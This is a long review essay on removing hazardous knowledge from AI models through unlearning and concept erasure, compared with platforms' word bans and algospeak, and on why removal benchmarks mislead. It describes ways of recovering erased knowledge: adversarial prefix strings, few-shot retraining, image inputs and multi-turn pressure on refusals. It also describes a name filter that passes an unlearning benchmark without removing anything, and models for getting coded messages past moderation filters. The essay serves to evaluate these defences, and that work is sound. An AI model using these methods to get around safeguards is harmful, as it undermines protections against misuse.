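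A later partial replication suggests that this difference matters. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city task with the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B. Training small additions to every layer almost completely failed to teach the model the city's identity, but training an addition to one middle layer worked to some extent. The researchers found that these single-layer additions acted much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They suggest that the vector pushes the model towards a concept it already represents, and that the model then draws on its existing knowledge of that concept. If so, the vector could not work this way in a model that had never formed the concept. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it on a filtered model.

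Other studies have found related abilities. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on examples of insecure code could report that they wrote insecure code. Such results mostly concern a model's behaviour, not its ability to recover missing facts about the world. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tested how models generalise from new facts added to their training. Models with more earlier training generalised better, but larger models generalised worse when the added data stayed the same, so we can't assume that larger models will always generalise better.

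A model that seems to have inferred something may also have learned it from a few passages that a filter missed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives the example of GPT-2, which seemed to gain knowledge absent from its training data. That data was in English but contained occasional fragments of French. The paper also notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so filtering out whole documents deletes good data too.

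Some of these studies found that models could not answer questions about a filtered subject, and others found that different models could infer simple hidden facts from scattered examples. None of them filtered out a subject and then asked a strong reasoning model to work it out from the science that remained, so the claim that a model could rebuild a whole dangerous capability this way still rests on argument rather than experiment.

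### Facts that are easy to find but hard to combine

Removing scientific knowledge from a model could still be useful when every fact is already public, because finding the facts may be only a small part of the work. Someone restoring an old church organ might find every necessary technique in manuals and journals and still not know which ones suit that organ, or in what order to use them.

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in a benchmark of 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones across 12 disciplines. Its scoring system extracts up to ten technical claims from a model's answer, searches for each one online and in specialist databases, and gives it two ratings. Coverage is how easy the information is to find, and the synthesis barrier is how hard it would be to combine the scattered sources into the form the model provided. An answer can therefore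 receive a high risk rating even if every claim in it is public.

To check the approach, three doctoral researchers each scored answers to 173 questions. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.57 when they gave a single score for overall harm, 0.77 when they judged only how much risk an answer added to what was already public, and 0.81 when they judged whether someone could carry out its instructions. Separating the questions made the judgements more consistent, though people can agree and still be wrong about how hard something would be. The synthesis barrier is an estimate, and the study did not test it by having people do the integration themselves.

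They also compared 31 systems, including research agents, which search for sources and combine them into a report. The agents' average harm score was 32.3% higher than that of standard language models. This fits the concern that models can lower the synthesis barrier, but it does not isolate that effect, because the agents also refused far fewer requests and refusals count as zero in the score.

If a developer removes a public fact from a model, an agent using that model can still look the fact up. The ability to judge sources and fit them together is more valuable to an attacker, but no filter on biology papers would remove it, and it is also what makes a model useful to scientists.

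### The dual-use dilemma

The case for removal is strongest for knowledge that few people need and that could contribute to a catastrophe. Users have repeatedly found ways around refusals, but a model that truly lacks the knowledge has nothing to reveal when its refusals fail. Removal before release is especially attractive for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them.

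Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, acknowledge that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. Barez and colleagues add that a model without knowledge of security vulnerabilities might miss them in code it writes, so some safety measures may depend on the knowledge a developer wants to remove. Barez and colleagues consider unlearning better suited to privacy, where the target is a specific piece of data, than to controlling capabilities.

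Some researchers hope to make the choice less stark with more precise edits. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, starts with pairs of similar questions, one harmless and one hazardous. The method records the model's internal activity on the harmless questions and finds the main directions in which it varies. If the columns of a matrix V are these directions, at right angles to each other and each of length 1, the method replaces a proposed change ΔW to the model's weights with

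ΔW · (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by I − VVᵀ removes any activity that lies along the protected directions. For example, suppose the activity has two components and harmless questions use only the first. A hazardous question that produces the activity (3, 2) is then reduced to (0, 2) before the edit acts on it. The edit can change how the model handles the second component, but not the first.

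The share of hazardous requests that Qwen3.5-4B answered fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and its accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 100%. For a Gemma model, the share fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A second version of the method, which needs no training, barely reduced Gemma's WMDP cybersecurity score, from 41.1% to 39.1%, but it reduced a Granite model's score from 38.4% to 31.5%.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the protected directions, which Ronchetti estimated from a sample of harmless questions. The method could still impair the model's knowledge of useful science that the sample did not represent. Whatever a hazardous answer has in common with ordinary science lies largely in the protected directions, so the method preserves it by design. This keeps the model useful to scientists, but it also leaves the model with most of the parts from which it might reconstruct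 the answer.

Developers could also give different people different versions of a model. Li and colleagues suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. REX could produce both versions from one model. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company train a filtered model and let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. The model's ability to use information in its prompt, which was a weakness in their tests, would then be an advantage.

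All these arrangements require the company to verify who its users are and decide which purposes are legitimate. They also work only while the company controls access to the model. A company that publishes a model's weights has to choose one version for everyone, including the virologist, the student and the attacker.

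## What happened when platforms suppressed words?

Social media companies have restricted words and hashtags for more than a decade. This is suppression rather than erasure, because users still have the idea in mind after a platform blocks the word. The results show how people communicate a suppressed idea in other wording, but not whether anyone could rebuild an idea that had been erased. They are therefore relevant to AI models only where a model has kept a concept and lost its name.

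### Instagram's restricted tags

In February 2012, the Huffington Post published a widely read article about Tumblr blogs that promoted eating disorders. By May, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had announced plans to limit such content. Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags and attached warnings to others.

In 2016, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published a study of the aftermath, based on 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 in communities that treated eating disorders as a lifestyle. Users had replaced the restricted tags with misspelled versions, which became more complex over time. Participation and support for eating disorders were 15–30% higher in the communities that used these variants. According to Georgia Tech's press release, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), their posts also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts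 of suicide more often than those of the larger community. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues examined over two million Instagram posts and found that spelling variation became more frequent over time.

This observational study can't establish that banning words makes the problem worse, although the press release's full headline says it does. The researchers had no comparison group from a similar community that Instagram had left alone. Instagram was growing quickly in those years, so activity might have risen anyway.

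The restrictions may also have changed who was posting. Suppose 90 casual users and 10 committed users share a tag and post equally often. The casual users mention self-harm in 1% of their posts and the committed users in 10%, for an average of 1.9%. If Instagram restricts the tag, and the casual users stop using it while the committed users move to a misspelled version, the average under the new tag is 10%. That is about five times as high, although nobody mentions self-harm more often than before.

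Variant spellings can also serve purposes other than evasion. Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders, so some users may have adopted a variant to show that they belonged. Others stopped tagging their posts, and a study that searches by tag would miss those posts.

The study shows that the communities survived the restrictions and that the variants spread. We don't know how many people never found these communities because their search for the ordinary word failed, and that number matters most for judging whether the policy helped.

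Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but adding links to help organisations to the results page. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. Both ideas use the search to reach someone who may need help, without giving users a reason to invent a new spelling.

### Who uses algospeak, and why

Algospeak is altered or coded wording that people use because they expect automated moderation to act on the plain words. Two widely reported examples are "seggs" for "sex" and "le dollar bean", which comes from a spelling of "lesbian" with a dollar sign. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) point out that traditional codes keep other people from understanding a message, while algospeak is meant to be clear to as many people as possible and obscure only to a machine.

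In June and July 2022, 19 creators on TikTok told interviewers why they used it. They lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, and each had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Their subjects included sex education, LGBTQ+ life, books, comedy and pole dancing. They generally believed that TikTok's published rules allowed these subjects but that its automated system restricted them anyway.

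Many complained that the system ignored context. One creator who made educational videos about sexual assault had a video taken down for harassment after writing out the word "harassment" in it. A sex educator lost a video with an anatomical diagram but saw explicit videos stay up. Another creator said that TikTok hid their video about LGBTQ+ issues ten times before showing it to a wide audience on the eleventh attempt.

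These are the creators' own explanations, and they couldn't see why TikTok had acted. Some suspected that other users had reported their videos out of spite, in which case a word filter might not have been involved.

The creators worked out the supposed rules by trial and error, reading the guidelines and watching what others did. One named a sex toy in a video, lost the video's sound, and concluded that TikTok kept a secret list of words. Most thought the system checked captions, hashtags and on-screen text, and some thought it also checked speech. They disagreed about which subjects were risky. A creator who talked openly about abortion rights was surprised that others felt they had to disguise the word "abortion".

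Such beliefs are hard to correct from experience. A creator who changes a word and sees the video do well will naturally credit the change. The plain version might have done just as well, but a creator who always changes the word never finds out.

The interviewers recruited people who had already used algospeak, and only 19 of the 198 they contacted took part. The interviews therefore show some users' motives but not how common those motives are. Other people use coded wording to spread hate or harass someone. As with the memes whose picture and caption are each harmless, a moderator has to consider the whole post. A platform that treated every altered word as a violation would punish sex educators as well as harassers.

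Trust in the platform may also affect who self-censors. On TikTok, unverified accounts that post true-crime videos disguise words about violent crime noticeably more often than major news outlets with verified accounts, even though TikTok's guidelines make exceptions for educational and documentary material.

### Guessing at the rules in 200,000 videos

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured how often people alter words, which interviews can't show, using 200,913 Chinese-language videos from 96 YouTube channels. The videos summarise films, with captions embedded in the picture. At least 73 of the channels also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually had many more followers.

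Zhao extracted the captions with software and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suggest which words the creators had altered. Zhao then checked the suggestions by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. It covers only cases where Latin letters replaced Chinese characters. In one caption, the letter L replaced the second character of the word for "elf". Creators also use pictures, split words or leave them out, so the study underestimates how much they alter.

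About 80% of the channels altered at least one word, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. The rates varied by subject:

| Subject | Altered uses | Plain uses | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.3% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
| "First", "most" and similar words | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |
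| Crime | 3,241 | 211,921 | 1.5% |

Across all 15 subjects in the study, creators used altered words about 90,000 times and plain ones about 3.2 million times. Even for words that someone had disguised, they used the plain form about 97% of the time. Film summaries are full of violence, so the rate of disguise is probably lower in videos about pets or comedy.

Creators probably hide the words "first" and "most" because China's advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best". Platforms enforce this rule strictly against merchants, and creators seem to have extended it to film summaries.

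### What commercial filters flagged

Zhao also checked the creators' choices against two commercial tools, Cizhua and Check51, which creators use to check text before posting. Zhao restored the altered words to their plain forms, took a random 5% of the text and ran it through both tools. The sample contained 171 words that creators had altered, and at least one tool flagged 61 of them (36%).

The tools also flagged words that the creators had left unaltered, 947 times for Cizhua and 3,116 times for Check51. The two tools often gave different reasons for flagging the same word. Cizhua's most common reason was uncivilised or violent language, while Check51's was the advertising law or earlier penalty cases.

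People who had studied the same platforms came to very different conclusions about which words were unsafe. The comparison doesn't establish whether the creators or the tools were right, because neither tool is Douyin's own filter. A company that sells warnings also has a reason to give too many, since a customer will notice a missed word more than an unnecessary flag.

Douyin has tried to correct some of these beliefs. Its vice-president, Liang Li, said the restrictions apply only to e-commerce, not to ordinary users. He described a common substitute for "money" as a response to a rumour and blamed unofficial guides that list supposedly sensitive words. Douyin also says it can moderate sensitive words even when people alter them, which would make altering them pointless. Creators still alter words anyway. Zhao attributes this partly to distrust, since creators have seen others penalised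 and their own audiences rise and fall without explanation.

Zhao expected creators to be more careful when they had money at stake, but the results were mixed. In the 498 videos where the creator read out an advertisement, the overall share of altered words was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in other videos, after accounting for caption length and differences between channels. A channel's follower count made no significant difference.

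Creators altered 3.0% of words such as "first" and "most" in videos with advertisements, compared with 2.2% in videos without advertisements that the same channels posted on the same day. They altered words about the police less often in videos with advertisements (1.3%) than in those without (3.3%). Creators may therefore pay closer attention to a published rule when it clearly applies to them. But there were few videos with advertisements, and Zhao could not explain why creators altered other words less in them.

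The dictionary contained almost no variations on the names of political leaders and almost nothing about LGBTQ+ subjects. Zhao suspects that creators avoided these subjects completely because the penalties would be too severe. Creators summarizing films may also have little reason to mention a political leader. If Zhao is right, counting altered words misses the most effective suppression, because people who have stopped discussing a subject don't need a code for it.

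Suppression can also spread beyond the platform where it began. Creators who post the same video on several platforms have to follow the rules of whichever one they believe is strictest, so people watching on YouTube see captions that the creators probably altered for Douyin.

### Why a substitute works only for a while

A filter acts on the form of a message, such as a particular string of letters, rather than on its meaning. If a platform blocks one spelling, a community that shares the meaning can agree on another and continue the conversation. Its members have to agree because a new word that nobody recognises communicates nothing, even though it gets past the filter.

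A substitute also becomes less useful as it becomes popular, because the people who maintain the filter learn it too. Several TikTok creators had noticed this. One expected the system to eventually recognize "seggs" as "sex". Another estimated that TikTok detected algospeak 10% of the time. When a term stops working, the community has to find another one and learn what it means.

Some readers will always misunderstand code words. The American actress Julia Fox left a comment that seemed unsympathetic on a TikTok post about sexual abuse because she did not know the code word the post used. She later apologised.

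Fillies and colleagues describe this trade-off mathematically. Let d be the amount of alteration in a message. U(d) is the share of readers who understand it, and D(d) is the probability that the filter detects it. Both fall as d rises. Someone who wants to reach people without being detected looks for the d that maximises

U(d) · [1 − D(d)]

They model understanding with an S-shaped curve:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

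The number α sets how steeply understanding falls, and β is the amount of alteration at which half the readers still understand. A community with more shared knowledge has a higher β. Detection can follow a similar curve with its own midpoint.

Suppose α is 1.5 for both curves, the midpoint is 4 for readers and the midpoint is 2 for the filter. These numbers are invented, but they show how the trade-off works:

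| Amount of alteration | Readers who understand | Chance of escaping the filter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 99% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| 3 | 82% | 82% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| 5 | 18% | 99% | 18% |

The writer does best at 3, where most readers still understand and the filter usually fails. If the filter improves until it recognises altered wording as often as readers do, the product becomes U · (1 − U), which is never more than 25%. Coded wording therefore depends on a gap between what the audience can understand and what the filter can detect. A platform can narrow that gap by improving its filter, and a community can widen it by building more shared knowledge.

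The formula also suggests that suppression could have some effect even when people get around it. Users who have to adopt a more obscure code must spend time teaching it, and newcomers will find it harder to join in. Fillies and colleagues argue that this helps moderators by making harmful messages more difficult to spread. Instagram's restrictions may have had this effect, but it would also leave a smaller and more committed group, which is a poor result if those are the people most at risk.

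### How well language models decode altered wording

Older filters matched words against a list, but a language model can use the rest of the sentence to work out what an altered word means. In 2024, GPT-4 could already decipher algospeak in many cases, especially when researchers gave it example sentences. Zhao's use of GPT-4o also suggests that models can do this, although the model had some training on examples and Zhao discarded its less plausible answers. Zhao also could not estimate how many altered words the model had missed. Some would be ambiguous to any reader, such as a common abbreviation in the captions that could mean either killing a person or a dead person.

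Fillies and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered each one in seven ways, including new spellings, abbreviations, pictures and code words. They applied each type of alteration at five levels, which produced 700 messages. Seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, then judged whether each message contained misinformation and tried to recover the original words.

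In 42 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration type, detection fell significantly as alteration increased. Word recovery fell significantly in 33. The type of alteration generally mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, could recover most words altered only in spelling, and it still flagged more than 80% of those messages at the highest level of alteration. The models had little trouble with well-known substitutions of numbers for letters.

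Code words were much harder to decode. When a message contained a single code word, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original only 40% of the time. But it could often still identify the message as misinformation, since a model can recognise a familiar false claim about masks without knowing every word. For all seven models, the fitted curve for recovering the words fell below half at about one code word or fewer, while the curve for detecting misinformation stayed above half until there were between 1.7 and 3.7.

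The curves for code words therefore fell in the opposite order from those in the invented example. The messages became unclear to a reader with no inside knowledge before they became safe from detection. Members of real communities would understand them better because they know the code words' meanings, which the models were not given. Fillies and colleagues tested no human readers, so they could not measure this advantage.

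The scoring may also have made the models look worse than they were. The researchers counted a reconstruction as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original, so a reasonable synonym might fail. And when enough words in a false statement have changed, it may no longer be literally false, so a model that answers "no misinformation" could be correct about the literal text. All the messages were in English and came from only 20 statements on one subject.

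Several of the seven models were small or already old when the paper appeared in May 2026, so stronger models may well do better. Even a very capable model can't work out an arbitrary code word from one sentence that gives no clue to its meaning. With many posts from the same community, it could compare how people use the word, much as GPT-3.5 identified a renamed city from thousands of statements about distances.

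Better decoding would not solve the problem that the TikTok creators described. A filter that recognizes "seggs" as "sex" but can't distinguish a lesson from pornography will restrict the sex educator again. The filter also has to identify a message's purpose, and a platform could start by improving this for messages that use plain words. Educators would then have less reason to use a code.

### Does algospeak improve a post's reach?

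Many creators are convinced that algospeak works. Emily Tran, who manages social media for a pelvic health centre, told Rewire News Group's *Sex Educators Are Self-Censoring Online to Avoid Content Bans. Does it Work?* (2026) that posts perform better with "a little bit of censorship". She said that engagement had fallen before she began to use algospeak.

*Fooled by the Algorithm* (Kabát, Prostináková Hossová and colleagues, 2025) examined this belief among sex educators. According to Rewire News Group, the researchers collected the 50 most recent Instagram posts from each of nine accounts that post in English, Slovak or Czech. Across the 450 posts, those without algospeak did not receive significantly fewer likes or shares than those with it.

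Kabát and colleagues describe self-censorship as ineffective in evading algorithms. The engagement figures cast doubt on the idea that plain words carry a large penalty, but they don't show that algospeak has no effect. Creators choose which posts to alter, and they probably alter the ones they consider most at risk. Suppose Instagram would normally show a risky post to half as many people as a safe one, and algospeak completely prevents this. The altered risky posts would then reach as many people as the plain safe posts, so researchers comparing the two would find no difference, even though algospeak had doubled the risky posts' reach.

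The sample also leaves out any post that Instagram removed before the researchers collected it. If plain wording led to more removals, the sample would contain only the plainly worded posts that Instagram had left up, and their engagement would look normal. Likes and shares also depend on how much people enjoy a post, so they only roughly indicate how many people Instagram showed it to. With nine accounts, one or two unusual creators could affect the result considerably.

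An experiment could test this more convincingly. Creators could prepare pairs of similar posts, randomly choose which post in each pair gets the altered wording, and record views and removals as well as likes. Repeating this over several months would also show whether a substitute loses its effect as the platform learns to detect it.

The answer matters because algospeak has drawbacks whether or not it works. Kabát and colleagues argue that writing "sex" with symbols in it reinforces the taboo that sex education is supposed to reduce. Experts interviewed by Rewire News Group made a similar point and warned of risks to sexual health. If the plain word would have reached just as many people, educators are accepting these drawbacks for no benefit. Otherwise, the platform is making them choose between using plain language and reaching more people.

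## What should a test of removal show before anyone relies on it?

A restriction that depends on a name can miss other expressions for the same idea, and people can look for them. In the platform studies, Instagram users replaced restricted hashtags with misspellings. Similarly, "kitten" can still produce a cat after a developer erases "cat" from an image model.

The comparison fails because communication on a platform relies on what viewers already know, whereas a model has to supply the content itself. Viewers understand "seggs" in a video because they know about sex, and TikTok can't remove that knowledge by changing its filter. Stable Diffusion could not supply the content for Sprigatito, the new Pokémon that Creţu and colleagues tested. So an idea's survival on a platform that restricted the word doesn't show that a concept would survive real erasure from a model.

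Algospeak also mostly renames whole concepts, as when someone writes "seggs" for "sex", so nobody has to assemble them from parts. The equivalent in a model is a synonym the edit missed, which is residue rather than recomposition.

A fixed list of test phrases goes out of date as users find new wordings, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't update the copies. Researchers who design removal methods can also read published test lists, so a method may do well on the listed questions and fail on slightly different ones.

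### Benchmarks that a name filter can pass

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) documented this problem in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. They surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on language-model unlearning and found that 82% used separate sets of questions about the material to forget and the material to keep. Almost a third of the papers used TOFU or WMDP. In TOFU, researchers train a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then try to make it forget some of those authors.

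In nearly every TOFU question-answer pair, the author's full name appears in the question or the answer. Thaker and colleagues wrote a simple filter that searched for the names of the forgotten authors and replaced any matching answer with a refusal. It blocked at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and none of the others. By the benchmark's standard, this was almost perfect unlearning, even though the filter had removed nothing from the model.

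Another test put two questions in the same prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten author invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model that had learned to refuse through preference training refused both. A model that used a classifier to spot questions about forgotten material answered both correctly, revealing information about the forgotten author.

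WMDP had a similar weakness. Thaker's team took ordinary science questions and replaced one wrong answer with a term that appears often in the unlearning data. The right answer was still there, so the change should not have mattered, and the original model generally did slightly better on the altered questions. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy on college biology fell by nearly 30%. The edited model was reacting to a term that a biology student could easily use.

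These experiments tested methods from 2023 and 2024, and newer methods may do better. But the flaw is in the design of the tests. A developer who asks about forgotten and retained material separately won't see how the model answers a question that involves both, and recomposition depends on connections between the two.

### Tests that teach the answer

Benchmarks can also make unlearning look worse than it is. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that some tests meant to find leftover knowledge (residue) by attacking the model instead put the knowledge back (resupply).

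One such attack uses a computer to search for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before a question, makes the model answer correctly. Earlier researchers had used it to raise an unlearned model's score on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compared how much information the string could hold with how much the answers would need. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000 and can carry log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits. Choosing among four answers takes 2 bits, and the test has about 1,300 questions:

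capacity of the string ≈ 100 × 15 = 1,500 bits

answers to 55% of the questions ≈ 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits

The string is therefore long enough to contain the answers, but it may not have contained them. The earlier researchers used fewer than ten questions in their search, so the answers to the other questions could hardly have entered the string, except perhaps through the original model, which also guided the search.

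Feng and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the material, then used that model and seven questions to search for a string. Placing the string before the questions raised the original Llama model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of this gain may come from better guessing rather than new knowledge of biology, for example if the string made the model more likely to choose the longest answer.

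Retraining a model on some facts can also improve its answers about others it never learned. Feng's team trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It then did significantly better on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known. The questions must have shared patterns that helped it guess. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing unrelated facts.

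Some recoveries do suggest that the knowledge survived unlearning. Feng and colleagues cite a model that scored 64.4% on the biology questions before unlearning with RMU, 29.9% afterwards, and 62.4% after retraining on just five examples from the retain set. Five examples of other material could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge had probably survived.

The result of a test also depends on how the tester reads the model's answers. The usual method checks only which letter, A to D, the model considers most likely. By that measure, the string attack brought an unlearned model's score on the biology questions to 53.9%. When Feng and colleagues had the model write its answers freely, the same attack brought the score to only 26.3%. Most of the knowledge appears to remain by the first measure, but hardly any by the second. Neither result is conclusive, because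 a string optimised for choosing letters may be poor at drawing out sentences.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) found that multiple-choice accuracy often errs in the other direction, overstating the success of unlearning. A tester can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for several question formats, along with a limit on how much information an attack may supply.

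### What should the tester compare the model with?

A low score means little without a reference point. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out that a model retrained without the forget set may still give partly correct answers by making sensible guesses. That retrained model is the ideal, but a model that refuses every question will score lower, so a benchmark that counts lower scores as better rewards refusal. TOFU originally compared each unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later studies that used TOFU left out the comparison.

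Yoon and colleagues give an example in which testing a model on the forgotten material isn't enough. Suppose a company has trained a model on a collection of worked mathematics solutions without permission and now has to remove them. If the model refuses to answer the questions in the collection, it will pass a test made from those questions. But it may still use a general skill it learned from the solutions on other problems. To find out, the company would have to test it on new problems and compare it with a model that wasn't trained on the collection.

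Even a retrained model may be an imperfect standard for comparison. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied models trained in stages, as nearly all current language models are. They proved that, for a simple kind of linear model, gradient ascent can make two models diverge if they learned the same data in different orders.

We can see why with a model that has a single weight θ. Let a be the value that fits the forget set best, so that the error is (θ − a)². Gradient ascent raises the error by moving θ away from a:

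θ ← θ + 2η(θ − a)

where η is the step size. Each step multiplies the distance from a by 1 + 2η, and therefore also multiplies the gap between any two models by the same factor. With η = 0.05, a gap of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. Two models that far apart cannot both behave like the same retrained model.

Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model on the same four datasets, changing only the position of the forget set in the sequence, then applied the same unlearning method. The loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20% between copies. Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned the forget set last.

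The result covers only methods that use the forget set alone, and many developers add a retain set. The theorem also compares both models with a single retrained one, but a developer who knew the original training order could follow it when retraining. A comparison model is therefore still the best way to tell whether a model has rebuilt a concept from other knowledge or kept traces of it, though small differences between the tested model and the comparison model may reflect training order rather than incomplete removal.

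According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), researchers have no unified standard for testing removal, which makes it hard to compare their results directly.

### Inputs other than text

Many tests of image models use only typed prompts. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, also tested inputs that people use to personalise or edit pictures. They used three methods, ESD, UCE and Receler, to erase ten everyday concepts such as airplanes and cats from Stable Diffusion 1.4. When a prompt named a concept, the original model drew it in 96% of images. After erasure, the rate was between 15% and 27%.

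With some non-text inputs, the target concept reappeared in more than 90% of images, even when Receler, which resisted adversarial prompts well, had been used to erase it. Weng and colleagues conclude that the methods disrupt the link between words and images without fully removing the concept.

This is only partly evidence that some of the concept remains in the model, because the tests derived these inputs from pictures of the target. Like the starting noise in the earlier experiments, such an input may put back some of what the developer erased.

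A developer who reports a recovery rate should also describe the tester's access to the model, because the rate can depend heavily on it. For one kind of input, the target concept appeared in 91% of images from a model edited with ESD when testers had full access to that model, and in 41% when they had to prepare the input on the original model instead. For Receler, the figures were 56% and 12%.

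### Erasing the ability to compose

A model that produces only black images would pass a test that only counts unwanted pictures. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, looked for subtler damage. They applied 16 methods for removing nudity to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then gave the edited models harmless prompts that required them to combine things, such as a green banana and a brown dog.

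The table shows some of the results. The composition score averages eight tests covering colour, shape, texture, number, position and other relations.

| Method | Nudity removed | Composition score | Both of two requested objects drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0% | 0.321 | 35.1% |
| SPM | 59.0% | 0.322 | 32.3% |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.267 | 24.2% |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | 26.8% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 34.3% |
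| SalUn | 100% | 0.166 | 3.5% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.052 | 0.3% |

EraseDiff would rank first in a test that measured only removal, although it almost destroyed the model. A model that can't put two objects in the same picture also can't rebuild a concept from its parts, so a developer might credit the erasure with preventing recomposition when it had only broken the model. The conditional defence rate guards against the same mistake with harmful pairs.

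Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removal and composition, but their figures are more encouraging. MACE removed less nudity than UCE and damaged composition more, while ACE removed nearly all of it and left the composition score unchanged. They also say the damage varies and is not inevitable. But averages can hide losses. ACE's score for placing objects in relation to each other fell by 31%, and its pictures matched harmless rewrites of the nudity prompts about 15% less well than the original model's did.

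The study covers one concept and an old model that was already bad at composition. In one test, the original model put objects in the right position only 3.3% of the time, so the reported fall of 38.5% means a drop to 2.0%. Newer models compose much better and would make a more sensitive test.

### Separating knowledge from refusal

A developer needs to know whether a language model lacks knowledge or refuses to share it. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in 12 commercial models. In chemistry and biology, the study used multiple-choice questions to estimate each model's knowledge, five-round conversations to test whether the model kept refusing, and another set of questions to measure how often it complied and how usable its answers were.

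Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for resisting pressure and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. The two models would have looked equally dangerous if only knowledge had been tested, and a test of refusal alone would not have shown how much knowledge they had.

Part of the difference came from outside the model. Claude Opus 4 returned an empty reply in 68% of the conversation turns, which the researchers attribute to a filter on Anthropic's service. They counted these replies as successful refusals. In the 76 conversations with no empty replies, Claude Opus 4 scored 69.4, much closer to DeepSeek's score. The filter may have let through an unusual selection of conversations, so 69.4 isn't an exact measure of the model without the filter. Claude Opus 4.5 also returned many empty replies, but its score barely changed when conversations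 containing them were excluded.

The approach in *FUSE* would suit testing removal methods, though the paper itself evaluates only models as companies offer them. Successful removal should lower the knowledge score and make answers less usable even when the model complies, whereas suppression should raise the refusal score without changing the other measures.

The knowledge score would need some changes first. It counts an empty reply as a wrong answer, so a filter can make a model look ignorant. Also, only 304 of the 3,773 questions are specific to hazards. Most cover prerequisite science, so a model that had lost the hazardous knowledge but kept ordinary chemistry could still score high.

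The scores for conversations and answers also have a weakness, because Jin, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Three human experts ranked the responses in a broadly similar order, but on average GPT-4o-mini rated the models' resistance 23.8 points higher than the experts did, and the harmfulness of answers 18.4 points higher. The researchers therefore use the scores to rank models, not to measure how dangerous each one is.

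### Difficulty as a number of tries

A removal rate of 95% sounds reassuring until we remember that users can try again. Creţu and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of tries someone needs. If each try succeeds with probability r, then all of n independent tries fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The number needed for a chance of success of at least α is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ α

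Take r = 0.05 and α = 0.9. After 44 tries the chance of at least one success is 89.5%, and after 45 it is 90.1%, so the answer is 45. The table gives the result for other rates, with the time needed if each try takes ten seconds:

| Success rate per try | Tries for a 90% chance | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 2 minutes |
| 5% | 45 | 8 minutes |
| 1% | 230 | 38 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 6.4 hours |

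Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as a harmless proxy and counted the tries needed for a 95% chance of generating an image of one. Ordinary prompts needed 12 tries on the filtered models with one dataset and 9 with the other. Needing 12 tries implies that each try had a 22% to 24% chance of success. After the filtered models were trained further on images of children, the number of tries needed was within one of the number for the unfiltered models.

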